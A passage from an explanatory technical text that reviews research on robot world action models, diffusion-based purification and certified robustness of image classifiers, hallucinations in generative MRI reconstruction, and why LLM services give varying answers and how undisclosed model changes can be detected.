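World action models combine the two approaches. They start from a video generation model and predict both how the scene will change and which actions the robot should take. Their supporters expect the video training to teach them how objects fall, slide and fold, which a model trained on captions is less likely to know. Video is also plentiful, and a world action model can learn how towels move from footage of a person folding one, even though the footage contains no robot commands.

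The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* reports on a survey of about a hundred papers, which divides world action models into two forms. A cascaded model first generates a picture or video of what should happen, such as a mug standing on a shelf. A separate part then works out which actions would turn the present scene into that one, a step engineers call inverse dynamics. Some cascaded models predict a compressed representation instead of visible images, which saves computation.

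A joint model generates the predicted future and the robot's actions in one process. Some joint models generate both as a single series of tokens, and others remove noise from video and actions in parallel. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) describes training in which the noise levels of the video and the actions vary independently. The part of the model that produces actions therefore learns to work with future video that ranges from clear to almost pure noise.

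Generating video is slow. According to The Decoder, a joint model called DreamZero makes about seven predictions a second, while conventional robot controllers run at about fifty. A robot can still act fifty times a second if each prediction contains a chunk of eight actions, but those actions are based on older observations than a conventional controller would use.

A realistic video may also be useless for control. The survey describes a benchmark that tests whether a robot could carry out the movement in a generated video, and many models that produced convincing video had success rates near zero. In a generated video, for example, a hand might pass through a drawer handle and the drawer might still open. The survey also reports finding no controlled comparison of the different designs under identical conditions.

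NVIDIA, which sells the processors and publishes the Cosmos models, says that world action models need fewer demonstrations and cope better with new environments than vision-language-action models. Its evidence in *Beyond VLAs* is weaker than the claim because the experiment doesn't compare the two kinds of model. NVIDIA trained two policies with the same method, data and computing power, starting from different versions of Cosmos 3. The policy whose starting version had already learned from action data in several fields succeeded on 36.8% of tasks in a simulated benchmark, and the other on 28.1%. NVIDIA attributes the improvement to the architecture, but both policies started from Cosmos 3 and differed in what their starting versions had learned, so the result supports broader training data.

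### Does the robot need to predict the future at runtime?

Learning to predict video might help a world action model by giving it a better internal representation of objects and movement. The model could then stop generating video once training ends. Alternatively, the generated video might itself guide the choice of actions, so the model would have to keep generating it at every call.

*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to predict both future video and actions during training, but doesn't generate video at runtime. During training, the part that produces actions never receives the future frames. At runtime, the system passes the current image through the video model once and computes the actions from the result.

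They compared it with versions that do generate video at runtime, and with one that never learned to predict video. All versions used the same 5-billion-parameter video model. RoboTwin has more than 50 simulated tasks for robots with two arms, and LIBERO has 40 for robots with one.

| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Video prediction in training only (Fast-WAM) | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions generated together at runtime | 90.6% | 98.5% |
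| Video generated first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video prediction at all | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Fast-WAM, which doesn't generate video at runtime, did no worse on RoboTwin than a version that generates video first, and less than one percentage point worse on LIBERO overall. The largest gap was on LIBERO's long tasks, where Fast-WAM succeeded 95.2% of the time and the other version 97.6%. Removing video prediction from training lowered success rates by four to eight points.

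The averages don't show the large differences between tasks. Generating video first evidently changed what the robot did, sometimes for the worse. On the RoboTwin task of pressing a stapler, Fast-WAM succeeded in 90 of 100 trials in uncluttered scenes, while the version that generates video first succeeded in only 50. When the task was to move the stapler onto a pad, Fast-WAM had 77 successes and the other version had 89.

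On a physical robot that folded towels, the version that generates video first succeeded most often of the four, but Fast-WAM finished faster. The version trained without video prediction succeeded 10% of the time. Each call took 190 milliseconds with Fast-WAM and 810 milliseconds with the version that generates video first. At 50 actions a second, a robot would carry out about 40 actions in 810 milliseconds, but these models produce actions in chunks of 32, so it would run out and have to wait.

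Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may be useful mainly in training. But their tests used tasks and scenes that resembled the training data. The towel robot learned from 60 hours of towel folding. RoboTwin's test scenes had random clutter and lighting, but so did 25,000 of the 27,500 demonstrations.

Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, tested the same idea in environments new to the robot. They used DROID, a collection of 95,000 recorded robot movements from 564 scenes, to train their own copy of Fast-WAM and a model that generates video first. Both models then attempted three simulated and three physical tasks. Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% of the simulated trials and 13.3% of the physical ones, while the model that generates video succeeded in 96.7% and 80.0%.

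Fast-WAM often failed to follow the instruction. It handled objects unrelated to the task, or missed a grasp and moved on to something else. When the task was to put three blocks in a bowl, it placed at least one in 80% of trials but never all three. The video model could still generate plausible futures in these environments, so it had learned the relevant information, but Fast-WAM didn't use it when acting.

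In a milder test, Kapoor and colleagues trained the models on LIBERO and then changed the objects, their positions, the wording of the instructions or the task itself. Generating video helped much less here, with success rates of 54.4% against 51.3% when they trained the video and action parts separately. Both models succeeded only about 11% of the time when objects were moved, so generating video doesn't by itself make a robot flexible.

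The lack of generated video at runtime can't fully explain Fast-WAM's 9.2% success rate on DROID. π0.5, a vision-language-action model that also produces actions without generating video, succeeded in 65% of the same simulated trials. Its training differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that a robot can often succeed in a new environment without a predicted future. Kapoor and colleagues also trained the Fast-WAM model themselves, and its designers might have got better results from it.

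Kapoor and colleagues' own system, iWAM, takes a middle course. A video model normally turns random noise into a predicted future through many small steps, and each starting noise leads to one particular future. They trained theirs to summarise all those steps in a single pass. At runtime, iWAM draws some noise, runs one pass and computes actions from the model's internal activity, without producing a picture.

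Training this way requires the noise to match the demonstration. If the recorded robot picks up a cup by its handle but the noise leads to a future in which it grasps the rim, the system would learn to pair one future with the actions for another. iWAM avoids this by running the video model backwards from the recorded future to find the noise that leads to it. A version that used unmatched noise did as well as iWAM on LIBERO, where the demonstrations resemble each other, but succeeded in fewer than 3% of the simulated DROID trials.

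A fast version of iWAM succeeded in 91.7% of the simulated DROID trials and 85.0% of the physical ones, with about a sixth of the delay of the model that generates video first. In the physical trials, which covered three tasks with 20 trials each, the fast version succeeded 51 times and the video-first model 48 times (80%), so they did about equally well. Fast-WAM succeeded eight times, and that difference is too large to be chance.

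Both studies found that the robot hardly needs generated video when its surroundings resemble the training data, and neither found that it needs finished images. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, also concludes that prediction can improve actions even if the robot doesn't generate visible futures at runtime. The two studies disagree about unfamiliar surroundings, where Kapoor and colleagues have the only direct comparison. A robot that folds the same towels in the same laundry can probably work without prediction. For a robot that has to work in unfamiliar kitchens, the evidence so far favours some computation about a particular future, although it comes from one team and six tasks.

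Robots can also use runtime prediction to check a movement before making it, a use that success rates don't measure. The Decoder reports that the survey recognizes this possibility but also warns that a confident, wrong prediction can start a long chain of actions that is hard to stop. NVIDIA's Cosmos policy can output both actions and a video of their expected result. Because one model produces both, an error can affect them in the same way. If the model treats a full jug as empty, it may choose too weak a grip and also generate a video in which the jug lifts smoothly.

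## Can a generative model repair an input before another component uses it?

A generative model can also repair an image before another component receives it. The image may need repair because somebody tampered with it or because a medical scanner took too few measurements. The model fills the gaps with what it learned from ordinary images, so the repaired image can look realistic but still contain errors.

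### Adding noise to remove tampering

An online marketplace might block photos of weapons with a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. A seller can make the classifier label a knife as a spoon by changing the photo's pixels too slightly for people to notice. Developers can train the classifier on tampered photos, a method called adversarial training, but this mainly protects against the kinds of tampering in the training set.

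Diffusion purification leaves the classifier as it is. The system adds random noise to the uploaded photo, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to the classifier. The noisy photo is

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

Here x is the uploaded photo, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the photo remains. The diffusion model was trained on untampered images, so it should turn the noisy photo into an ordinary image with the same content.

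Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced this method as DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). For small photos, they ran a tenth of the full noising process, which makes α about 0.90 with the usual settings. With colour values scaled from −1 to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the largest change their tests allowed an attacker to make to any value.

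More noise hides more of the tampering but also more of the picture. If α were 0, the model would receive only noise and generate an unrelated image. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied the amount of noise from 30 to 300 steps of a 1,000-step noising process. As the noise increased, accuracy on untampered photos fell throughout, while accuracy on tampered photos rose up to about 200 steps and then fell.

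### Why early tests overstated the protection

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels. With DiffPure, the classifier labelled 70.64% of the tampered photos correctly, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design. Accuracy with DiffPure on untampered photos was 89.02%. On ImageNet, which has larger photos in 1,000 categories, accuracy with DiffPure on tampered photos was 40.93%, about three percentage points higher than that of the best adversarially trained classifier.

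These figures are reliable only if the attack used to measure them was strong. An attacker who knows the whole system calculates its gradient, which shows how to change each colour value to increase the classifier's error. The attacker makes a small change in that direction and repeats the calculation, perhaps 200 times. With DiffPure, the calculation has to run backwards through every denoising step. Storing all those steps took too much memory to be practical, so Nie and colleagues estimated the gradient with a numerical shortcut, the adjoint method.

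If the estimate is inaccurate, the attacker changes the input in poor directions and misses a small change that would fool the classifier, so the defence looks stronger than it is. Lee and Kim kept the attack the same but calculated gradients directly through a shortened version of the denoising process, and DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.38% to 46.84%. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks that Nie and colleagues had used, left accuracy at 63.60% even with the better gradients.

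Later researchers calculated exact gradients by saving only the image at each step and recomputing everything else, which takes more time but much less memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) used this method for two attacks on 510 photos, and *ADBM* (2024) reports a similar test.

| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | How the attacker got the gradient | Tampered photos labelled correctly |
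|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Shortened denoising process | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | Exact | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | 41.76% and 42.75% |

On ImageNet, Du and colleagues measured 22% where Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93%. Du's team used only 100 photos, so the true figure could easily be eight points higher or lower, but even 30% would be far below the original result.

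After the corrections, purification also did worse than adversarial training, reversing the earlier result. In Lee and Kim's tests, the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size got 63% to 66% of tampered photos right, depending on the attack. Nie and colleagues had found that adding purification could improve such classifiers further, but Lee and Kim found that it made them worse, lowering one classifier's accuracy from 69% to 58%.

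The error can recur in new forms. *TARO* (2026) considers purifiers that search for a repaired image by optimisation. Common gradient software drops, by default, a term needed for a complete attack on such a purifier. An evaluator who doesn't change the default therefore runs an incomplete attack and gets no warning.

### Where the protection comes from

Liu and Wei (2025) found in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that DiffPure moves tampered photos further from the originals, although it was meant to bring them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the original was 1.08 for tampered photos and 3.64 for purified ones. The noise drawn during purification affected the result about 170 times as much as small differences between the uploaded photos did.

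Part of the protection from diffusion-based purification comes from the attacker not knowing which random numbers the system will draw. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker these numbers in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, and the defence lost most of its effect. Liu and Wei cite a figure of 16.8% for this test. An attacker could know the numbers in practice if the system's random number generator starts from a predictable value.

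Some protection remains even then, because the diffusion model makes similar photos more alike. When Liu and Wei kept the random numbers fixed, versions of a photo that had been spread over a radius of 1.00 ended up within 0.24 of their centre.

Randomness also lets the seller try again with the same photo. If the marketplace catches a particular tampered photo 60% of the time, and each upload gets fresh noise, the probability that at least one of five uploads gets through is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Randomness also makes measurements of accuracy less reliable. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 photos three times, and accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one purification per photo and from 55% to 58% with 50.

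All these tests assume an attacker who knows the models, which many sellers won't. With Lee and Kim's own version of purification, which adds and removes noise eight times, the classifier labeled 89% of photos correctly against an attacker who could only submit images and observe the results. An attacker with full knowledge of the models reduced this to 56%. A marketplace that uses a publicly available diffusion model and classifier should plan for the lower figure.

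### A guarantee from many noisy copies

A better attack can always lower a measured accuracy. Randomised smoothing instead gives a mathematical limit that holds for every attack of a certain size. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, built a version from an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier:

1. The system makes many copies of the photo and adds different random noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
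2. A diffusion model removes the noise from each copy in a single pass.
3. The classifier labels each cleaned copy, and the system returns the most common label.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no tampering smaller than a radius R can change the result, where

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the distribution lies. If σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58.

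This is because tampering only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the width of the cloud, the two clouds mostly overlap, and most copies keep their label. In the worst case, tampering of size r lowers p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). With the numbers above, a change of 0.25 can lower p from 99% to no less than 91%. It takes a change of 0.58 to lower p to 50%, where the most common label could change.

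The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. An ImageNet photo in these tests has 150,528 such values. Within a radius of 0.5, an attacker can change one value by half its range, or every value equally by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the radius, such as most rotations of the photo. It also ensures only that the label stays the same, so if the system labelled a knife as a spoon before any tampering, it will still do so afterwards.

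Carlini and colleagues report that the system correctly labelled 71.1% of ImageNet photos with a guarantee against tampering up to a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points more than the best earlier method. It correctly labelled 82.8% of untampered photos. Larger radii require more noise, which removes more of the picture. With σ = 1, accuracy on untampered photos fell to 60.0%, and only 13.1% of photos had a correct label guaranteed up to a radius of 3.

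Estimating p for the guarantee also takes many model calls. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per photo on ImageNet and 100,000 on CIFAR-10, and each copy required one call to the diffusion model and one to the classifier. At the speeds they report, that takes one processor about four hours for an ImageNet photo and about two minutes for a CIFAR-10 photo. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the system can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.9993, which limits R to 0.80 when σ = 0.25.

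A marketplace could label a photo by a vote over perhaps ten copies, and abstain if the vote is close, but so few copies would give no useful guarantee for that photo. It could still certify a sample of photos before deployment to estimate how often small changes could alter the label.

The researchers removed the noise in one pass because it was faster and because the usual step-by-step process made the classifier less accurate. One pass gives a blurry picture that is mostly faithful to the original, while the step-by-step process adds fresh noise along the way and produces sharp details that the original photo may not have had. A step-by-step method without fresh noise did better than a single pass, but it needed 35 model evaluations per copy instead of one.

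### Filling gaps in a medical scan

Invented detail is more dangerous in a picture that a doctor will read. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures how strongly patterns of different widths and directions appear in the body, and software calculates a picture from these measurements. Taking a full set of measurements is slow, so hospitals often take fewer. At an acceleration factor of three, the scanner takes about a third of the full set, and many different pictures fit those measurements.

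Suppose the scanner measures only the total brightness of two neighbouring pixels, which is 10. Brightnesses of 5 and 5 fit the measurement, and so do 9 and 1. A reconstruction model favours whichever kind of picture was more common in its training data. If neighbouring pixels were usually similar, it will probably return 5 and 5, even if the true values are 9 and 1 because the patient has a small bright lesion.

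The same process can add a lesion. Suppose a scan with a cyst and a scan without one give identical measurements, and 1% of the training scans with these measurements had a cyst. A model that samples from the learned distribution will draw a cyst in 1% of its reconstructions whether or not the patient has one, so it adds a cyst for 1 in 100 healthy patients and removes the cyst for 99 in 100 patients who have one. A model that always returns the most likely reconstruction never adds a cyst but removes every real one. The reconstruction can be sharp in all of these cases.

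Both kinds of error occur with real scans. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) shows one reconstruction that adds a groove to the surface of the brain and another that omits a tear in the knee's cartilage.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) directly tests whether reconstruction loses details. The researchers pasted details, including a cyst and a mass, from one brain scan into another, choosing pairs for which the picture changed but the measurements stayed almost the same. They then reconstructed the altered scans with a U-Net, a neural network that returns one picture instead of sampling several. The results generally resembled the scans without the pasted details, so a patient with that cyst would have received a picture without it. Because the examples were specially chosen, they show that this error is possible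 but not how often it occurs among patients.

Researchers need images with known error locations to compare methods for detecting invented detail. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a test set made from 1,450 slices of high-quality brain scans. The researchers blurred each slice, lowered its resolution by a factor of four and altered its contrast to imitate a cheaper scanner with a weaker magnet. A diffusion model then made three reconstructions of each slice, one without deliberate errors and two with different kinds of invented detail in one to three small patches. The test set therefore has 2,900 images with maps of their deliberate errors, and 1,450 without deliberate errors for measuring false alarms. However, those 1,450 may also contain some invented detail, because a diffusion model made them too.

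*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) describes another method, which compares a reconstruction with the true image patch by patch. The researchers applied it to MRI scans at an acceleration factor of three and reviewed the flagged patches in four test images with a medical officer. A hospital can use such a comparison to choose a reconstruction method, but not to check a new patient's scan, because no true image exists for it.

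### What the next component has to receive

For a new patient, software can check a reconstruction by calculating what the scanner would have measured if the picture were correct and comparing this with the actual data. In the two-pixel example, brightnesses of 5 and 6 fail because they add up to 11 instead of 10. But the check can't tell whether the correct pair is 5 and 5 or 9 and 1, because both add up to 10. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* likewise finds that such a check detects only details that would change the measurements. Some methods enforce consistency with the measurements while they generate the picture. *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS* (2025) starts from another model's reconstruction and refines it with a diffusion model while keeping it close to the measured data.

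Purified photos often fail an equivalent check. If an attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 levels, the original photo must be within 8 levels of the upload everywhere. In Liu and Wei's measurements, the largest difference between a purified photo and the original averaged about 80 levels, which is too large for the purified photo to be within 8 levels of the upload. This may not matter to a classifier that only has to recognise a knife. But a component that reads a serial number from the purified photo could receive digits that the diffusion model made up, so it should work from the upload as well.

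The next component also needs information about which parts of the image are uncertain. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) recommends giving doctors a map of uncertainty or likely hallucinations along with the image. One way to make such a map is to generate many reconstructions from the same measurements and mark where they differ. If a cyst appears in three out of 100 reconstructions, the map can mark that spot, while any single reconstruction would probably show healthy tissue. But if the training scans contained no cysts, the 100 reconstructions may all miss a real one, and the map would not mark the error. The system should therefore also mark the details that the scanner's measurements could not distinguish, which it can calculate from the scanner's settings without the generative model.

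## Why can the same request give different answers?

Comparing many reconstructions of one scan works because a generative model can return a different picture each time. In most other systems, this variation is a nuisance. Suppose the help desk sends its model the message about the broken tills twice and gets "urgent" the first time and "normal" the second. The program may have drawn different tokens from the same probabilities. The server may have calculated slightly different probabilities. Or the provider may have changed the model, or the software around it, between the two calls.

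### Sampling and changed context

Deliberate sampling is the easiest cause to control. A developer can set the temperature to zero, so that the program always picks the most likely token, or can fix the seed, the number from which the program computes all its random-looking draws. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that a model call with a fixed seed is an ordinary function, so the same model, context, settings and arithmetic produce the same text.

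When a user repeats a request, the model often receives a different context. For example, a help desk's program may add retrieved passages and the customer's history to each message. If somebody edits the policy on payment failures between two calls, the context changes, and reusing the same seed can't correct for that. Developers who save the complete context of every call can rule this out first. In an agent, the context also contains the results of earlier actions, so one different token can lead to a different search or refund and change the context of every later call.

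### Why the order of addition matters

Even with identical contexts and a temperature of zero, most commercial services sometimes return different texts. This comes from the way computers round numbers. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding 1,000 and 4 first gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding 4 and 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

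A language model adds up thousands of products to get each of its internal numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that it is mostly wrong to blame varying answers on graphics processor cores finishing their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. The company's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time. The calculations that produce a model's next token normally don't use operations whose order depends on which core finishes first.

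The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is handling. A server processes requests from many customers in one batch to use the processor more efficiently. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole sum by itself. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and adds the partial sums at the end. The server therefore adds the numbers for the help desk's ticket in a different order at noon than at midnight. It would repeat its results exactly if every customer sent the same requests again, but no single customer controls that. Engineers call a calculation batch-invariant if the result for one request doesn't depend on which other requests the server processes with it.

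### From a rounding error to a different text

Rounding errors are tiny, so they change the chosen token only when the two best tokens have almost the same score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's top choices when it processed the same sequences alone and in batches of 32. The top choice of the model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the top two scores differed by less than 0.05, which was true of only 4.3% of positions overall.

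A rate of 0.19% per token hardly affects a one-word label, but it adds up in longer answers. If the changes were independent, an answer of 200 tokens would have a 32% chance of containing at least one, and an answer of 1,000 tokens an 85% chance. After the first change, the model continues from different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first one at a time and then in batches with other traffic. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most pairs had almost no further stretch in common after it.

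Thinking Machines showed the effect with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts had the same first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The remaining variation came from later near-ties between tokens. When the researchers replaced the standard calculations with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 texts were identical.

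The number format makes a large difference. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated their test on another processor with three formats. The top token changed at 320 positions with bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in commercial use, at 45 with the more precise float16, and at none with 32-bit numbers. However, using 32-bit numbers throughout roughly doubles the memory and computation.

They also found that the effect of batching can disappear at some sequence lengths. Batching made no difference to one model's scores with sequences of 512 tokens, but with 384 tokens and a batch of eight, it changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the positions. A developer who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the service was repeatable.

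These differences can affect accuracy as well as wording. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before answering. They varied the number and type of graphics processors and the batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at temperature zero, accuracy varied by up to 9% and response length by up to 9,000 tokens. These are the extremes for one small model, but a company that compares two models on different hardware could still mistake a gap of a few points for a difference in quality.

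A temperature above zero doesn't remove the numerical differences. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities in repeated runs of four models and found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, while those near 0 or 1 varied very little. If batching moved a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.51, the program would draw a different token with the same seed about once in 100 times. That is negligible compared with the variation from sampling itself, but it means a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same text on a shared server.

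### What repeatability costs

The direct remedy is to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, even when another order would be faster. Thinking Machines timed this on one graphics processor with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model than the one in the Feynman test. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after the researchers improved one part of the calculation. They had not tried hard to make either batch-invariant version fast.

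Developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, later added a batch-invariant mode, which makes answers repeatable. Gond and colleagues found that it processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than the normal mode on large jobs. It also slows down requests that don't need repeatable answers, because all requests in a batch go through the same calculations. A server handling 11 requests generated a total of 931 tokens per second in normal mode, but only 415 when one of the requests needed a repeatable answer.

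Their own system, LLM-42, checks only the requests that ask for repeatability. It resembles speculative decoding, except that the same model both proposes the tokens and checks them:

1. The server generates a block of tokens, for example 64, in ordinary batches with other customers' requests.
2. It recalculates the block in one pass that always contains the same number of tokens, so the order of addition never changes.
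3. It releases the tokens up to the first mismatch, adds the recalculated token at that position and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the intermediate results it had stored for the block with those from the check, so that small errors don't carry over to later tokens.

Each check produces at least one usable token, so the process can't get stuck. When one of 11 requests was repeatable, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens a second, only about 2% fewer than in normal mode.

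Checking a long block in one pass uses the processor better than checking several short ones separately, but an early mismatch wastes more work. In one test, the server regenerated about 7% of tokens with blocks of 32 and 46% with blocks of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short blocks from several requests together. Even when every request needed a repeatable answer, it regenerated between zero and 11% of tokens across eight workloads. It was faster than SGLang's batch-invariant mode on seven of those workloads and 6% slower on the eighth. All these tests used one model with 8 billion parameters, and faster batch-invariant software would reduce LLM-42's advantage.

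Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead, by training it to produce fewer near-ties. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = max(0, m − g)

Here g is the gap between the top two scores and m is the target gap. The target is twice the size that 99.9% of the measured rounding effects stayed below. If m is 1.5, a gap of 0.4 gets a penalty of 1.1, and a gap of 2 gets none.

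After this training, batching changed 38.1% of a small model's answers to school mathematics problems, compared with 53.8% after ordinary training on the same problems. But the share of correct answers also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%, and for most companies that loss would outweigh the gain in consistency. The training made near-ties rarer but did not reduce the rounding errors, so the remaining changes happened at gaps of the same size as before. Training on mathematics brought no improvement on programming tasks. The largest models trained this way had only about half a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

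### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

Making the arithmetic repeatable doesn't make the model more accurate. If the model wrongly labels the payment outage "low", a batch-invariant server will return "low" every time. Code that a model writes in advance is also repeatable, but it sometimes returned wrong values in the tests by Trooskens and colleagues.

Repeatability can hide how close a decision was. Suppose the model gives "urgent" a probability of 50.1% and "normal" 49.9%. With fixed arithmetic at temperature zero, the help desk gets "urgent" on every run and may conclude that the model is certain, even though an extra comma in the customer's message might have changed the label to "normal". Sampling repeatedly at a higher temperature, or looking at the probabilities, would show that the two labels were nearly tied.

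Repeatability is mainly useful for investigating problems. If a customer complains about a label, a developer can replay the call, get the same result and test whether a change to the instructions fixes it. Without repeatability, the developer can't tell whether the new instructions or a rounding difference changed the label.

### When the provider changes the service

A model service can also respond differently because its provider has changed it, which engineers call behavioural drift. The provider may have trained the model further or stored its parameters with fewer digits to save money. It may also have edited its hidden instructions to the model, adjusted a safety filter or started sending some requests to another model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls a change a "silent update" if it materially affects a system's behaviour and the provider doesn't disclose it.

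One study scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on what they publicly document about changes to those models. The average was 16.4 out of 37 points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. All nine offer version names with dates or numbers. Five document a name that always refers to one fixed version, and only two publish a list of which fixed version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times, so requests using that name have gone to different models.

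None of the nine companies published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests is the one described in the company's safety report. Six companies' terms of service also restrict benchmarking or certain competitive uses, which may discourage outside testing. One author did the scoring, although the other checked the evidence. The scores measure disclosure, so they don't show how often companies update models without announcing it.

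Faults in serving can have the same effect without anyone intending a change. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three overlapping faults had lowered the quality of Claude's answers during August and early September. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer contexts. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes removed the most likely token before the program chose one. Keeping to one version of a model doesn't protect a customer from faults like these, because the version name stays the same.

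### Detecting drift

A customer can detect some changes from the probabilities that a service returns with its tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate because of batching, so the method compares averages from many calls. Let aᵢ be the average for token i in the earlier period, bᵢ the average in the later one, and n the number of tokens. The difference between the periods is

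S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Suppose one token's average moved from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10. S is then (0.12 + 0.10) / 2, or 0.11. To check whether chance could explain this, the program mixes the calls from both periods, splits them at random into two groups and calculates S again. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of the random splits give 0.11 or more, the service has probably changed.

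In tests on small models with known changes, the method could detect a single step of further training. Running it hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Asking the model 100 algebra questions each hour would cost $332 a year, and this was slightly worse at telling changed models from unchanged ones.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because the parameters are public. None has been confirmed. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, and two didn't reply. The researchers counted only large shifts, so they probably missed small changes.

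The method also has practical limits. Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned these probabilities. A change in S also doesn't show whether the provider changed the model or only the hardware, or whether the answers got better or worse. The help desk would have to run its own tickets through the service to check the quality of the answers.

The test is harder when a service returns only text. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect a provider that answers a fraction of requests with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The tester must run the advertised model, so the method works only with open weights. For each answer, the tester uses their own copy of the model to calculate how improbable the tokens are, compares this with what the model would typically produce, and divides the difference by its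 standard deviation to get a score. The program first finds the temperature that best fits all the answers together, because an honest provider may use an unusual setting, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one of the tests, more than five such answers out of 200 raised an alarm.

Mei and colleagues measured false alarms on 26 services they classified as honest, and the highest rate was 6.9%. At that rate, a company that ran the test monthly would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should repeat a positive test before accusing anyone. Mei and colleagues also measured power, the probability of detecting a real substitution, by mixing in answers from other models. The table gives the results for 200 ordinary requests to a service advertising Qwen3.8-27B.

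| Model that replaced Qwen3.8-27B | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The test works well when the substitute comes from a different family, but it can fail completely when the substitute is the previous release of the same model. Doubling the number of requests didn't help in the worst case. An alarm also doesn't prove substitution, since one service that openly adds its own instructions to every request set off the alarm in 79% to 99% of tests. Because the test compares answers with the published model rather than with last month's answers, it detects drift only if the drift makes some answers unusual for that model.

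### Pinning versions and testing updates

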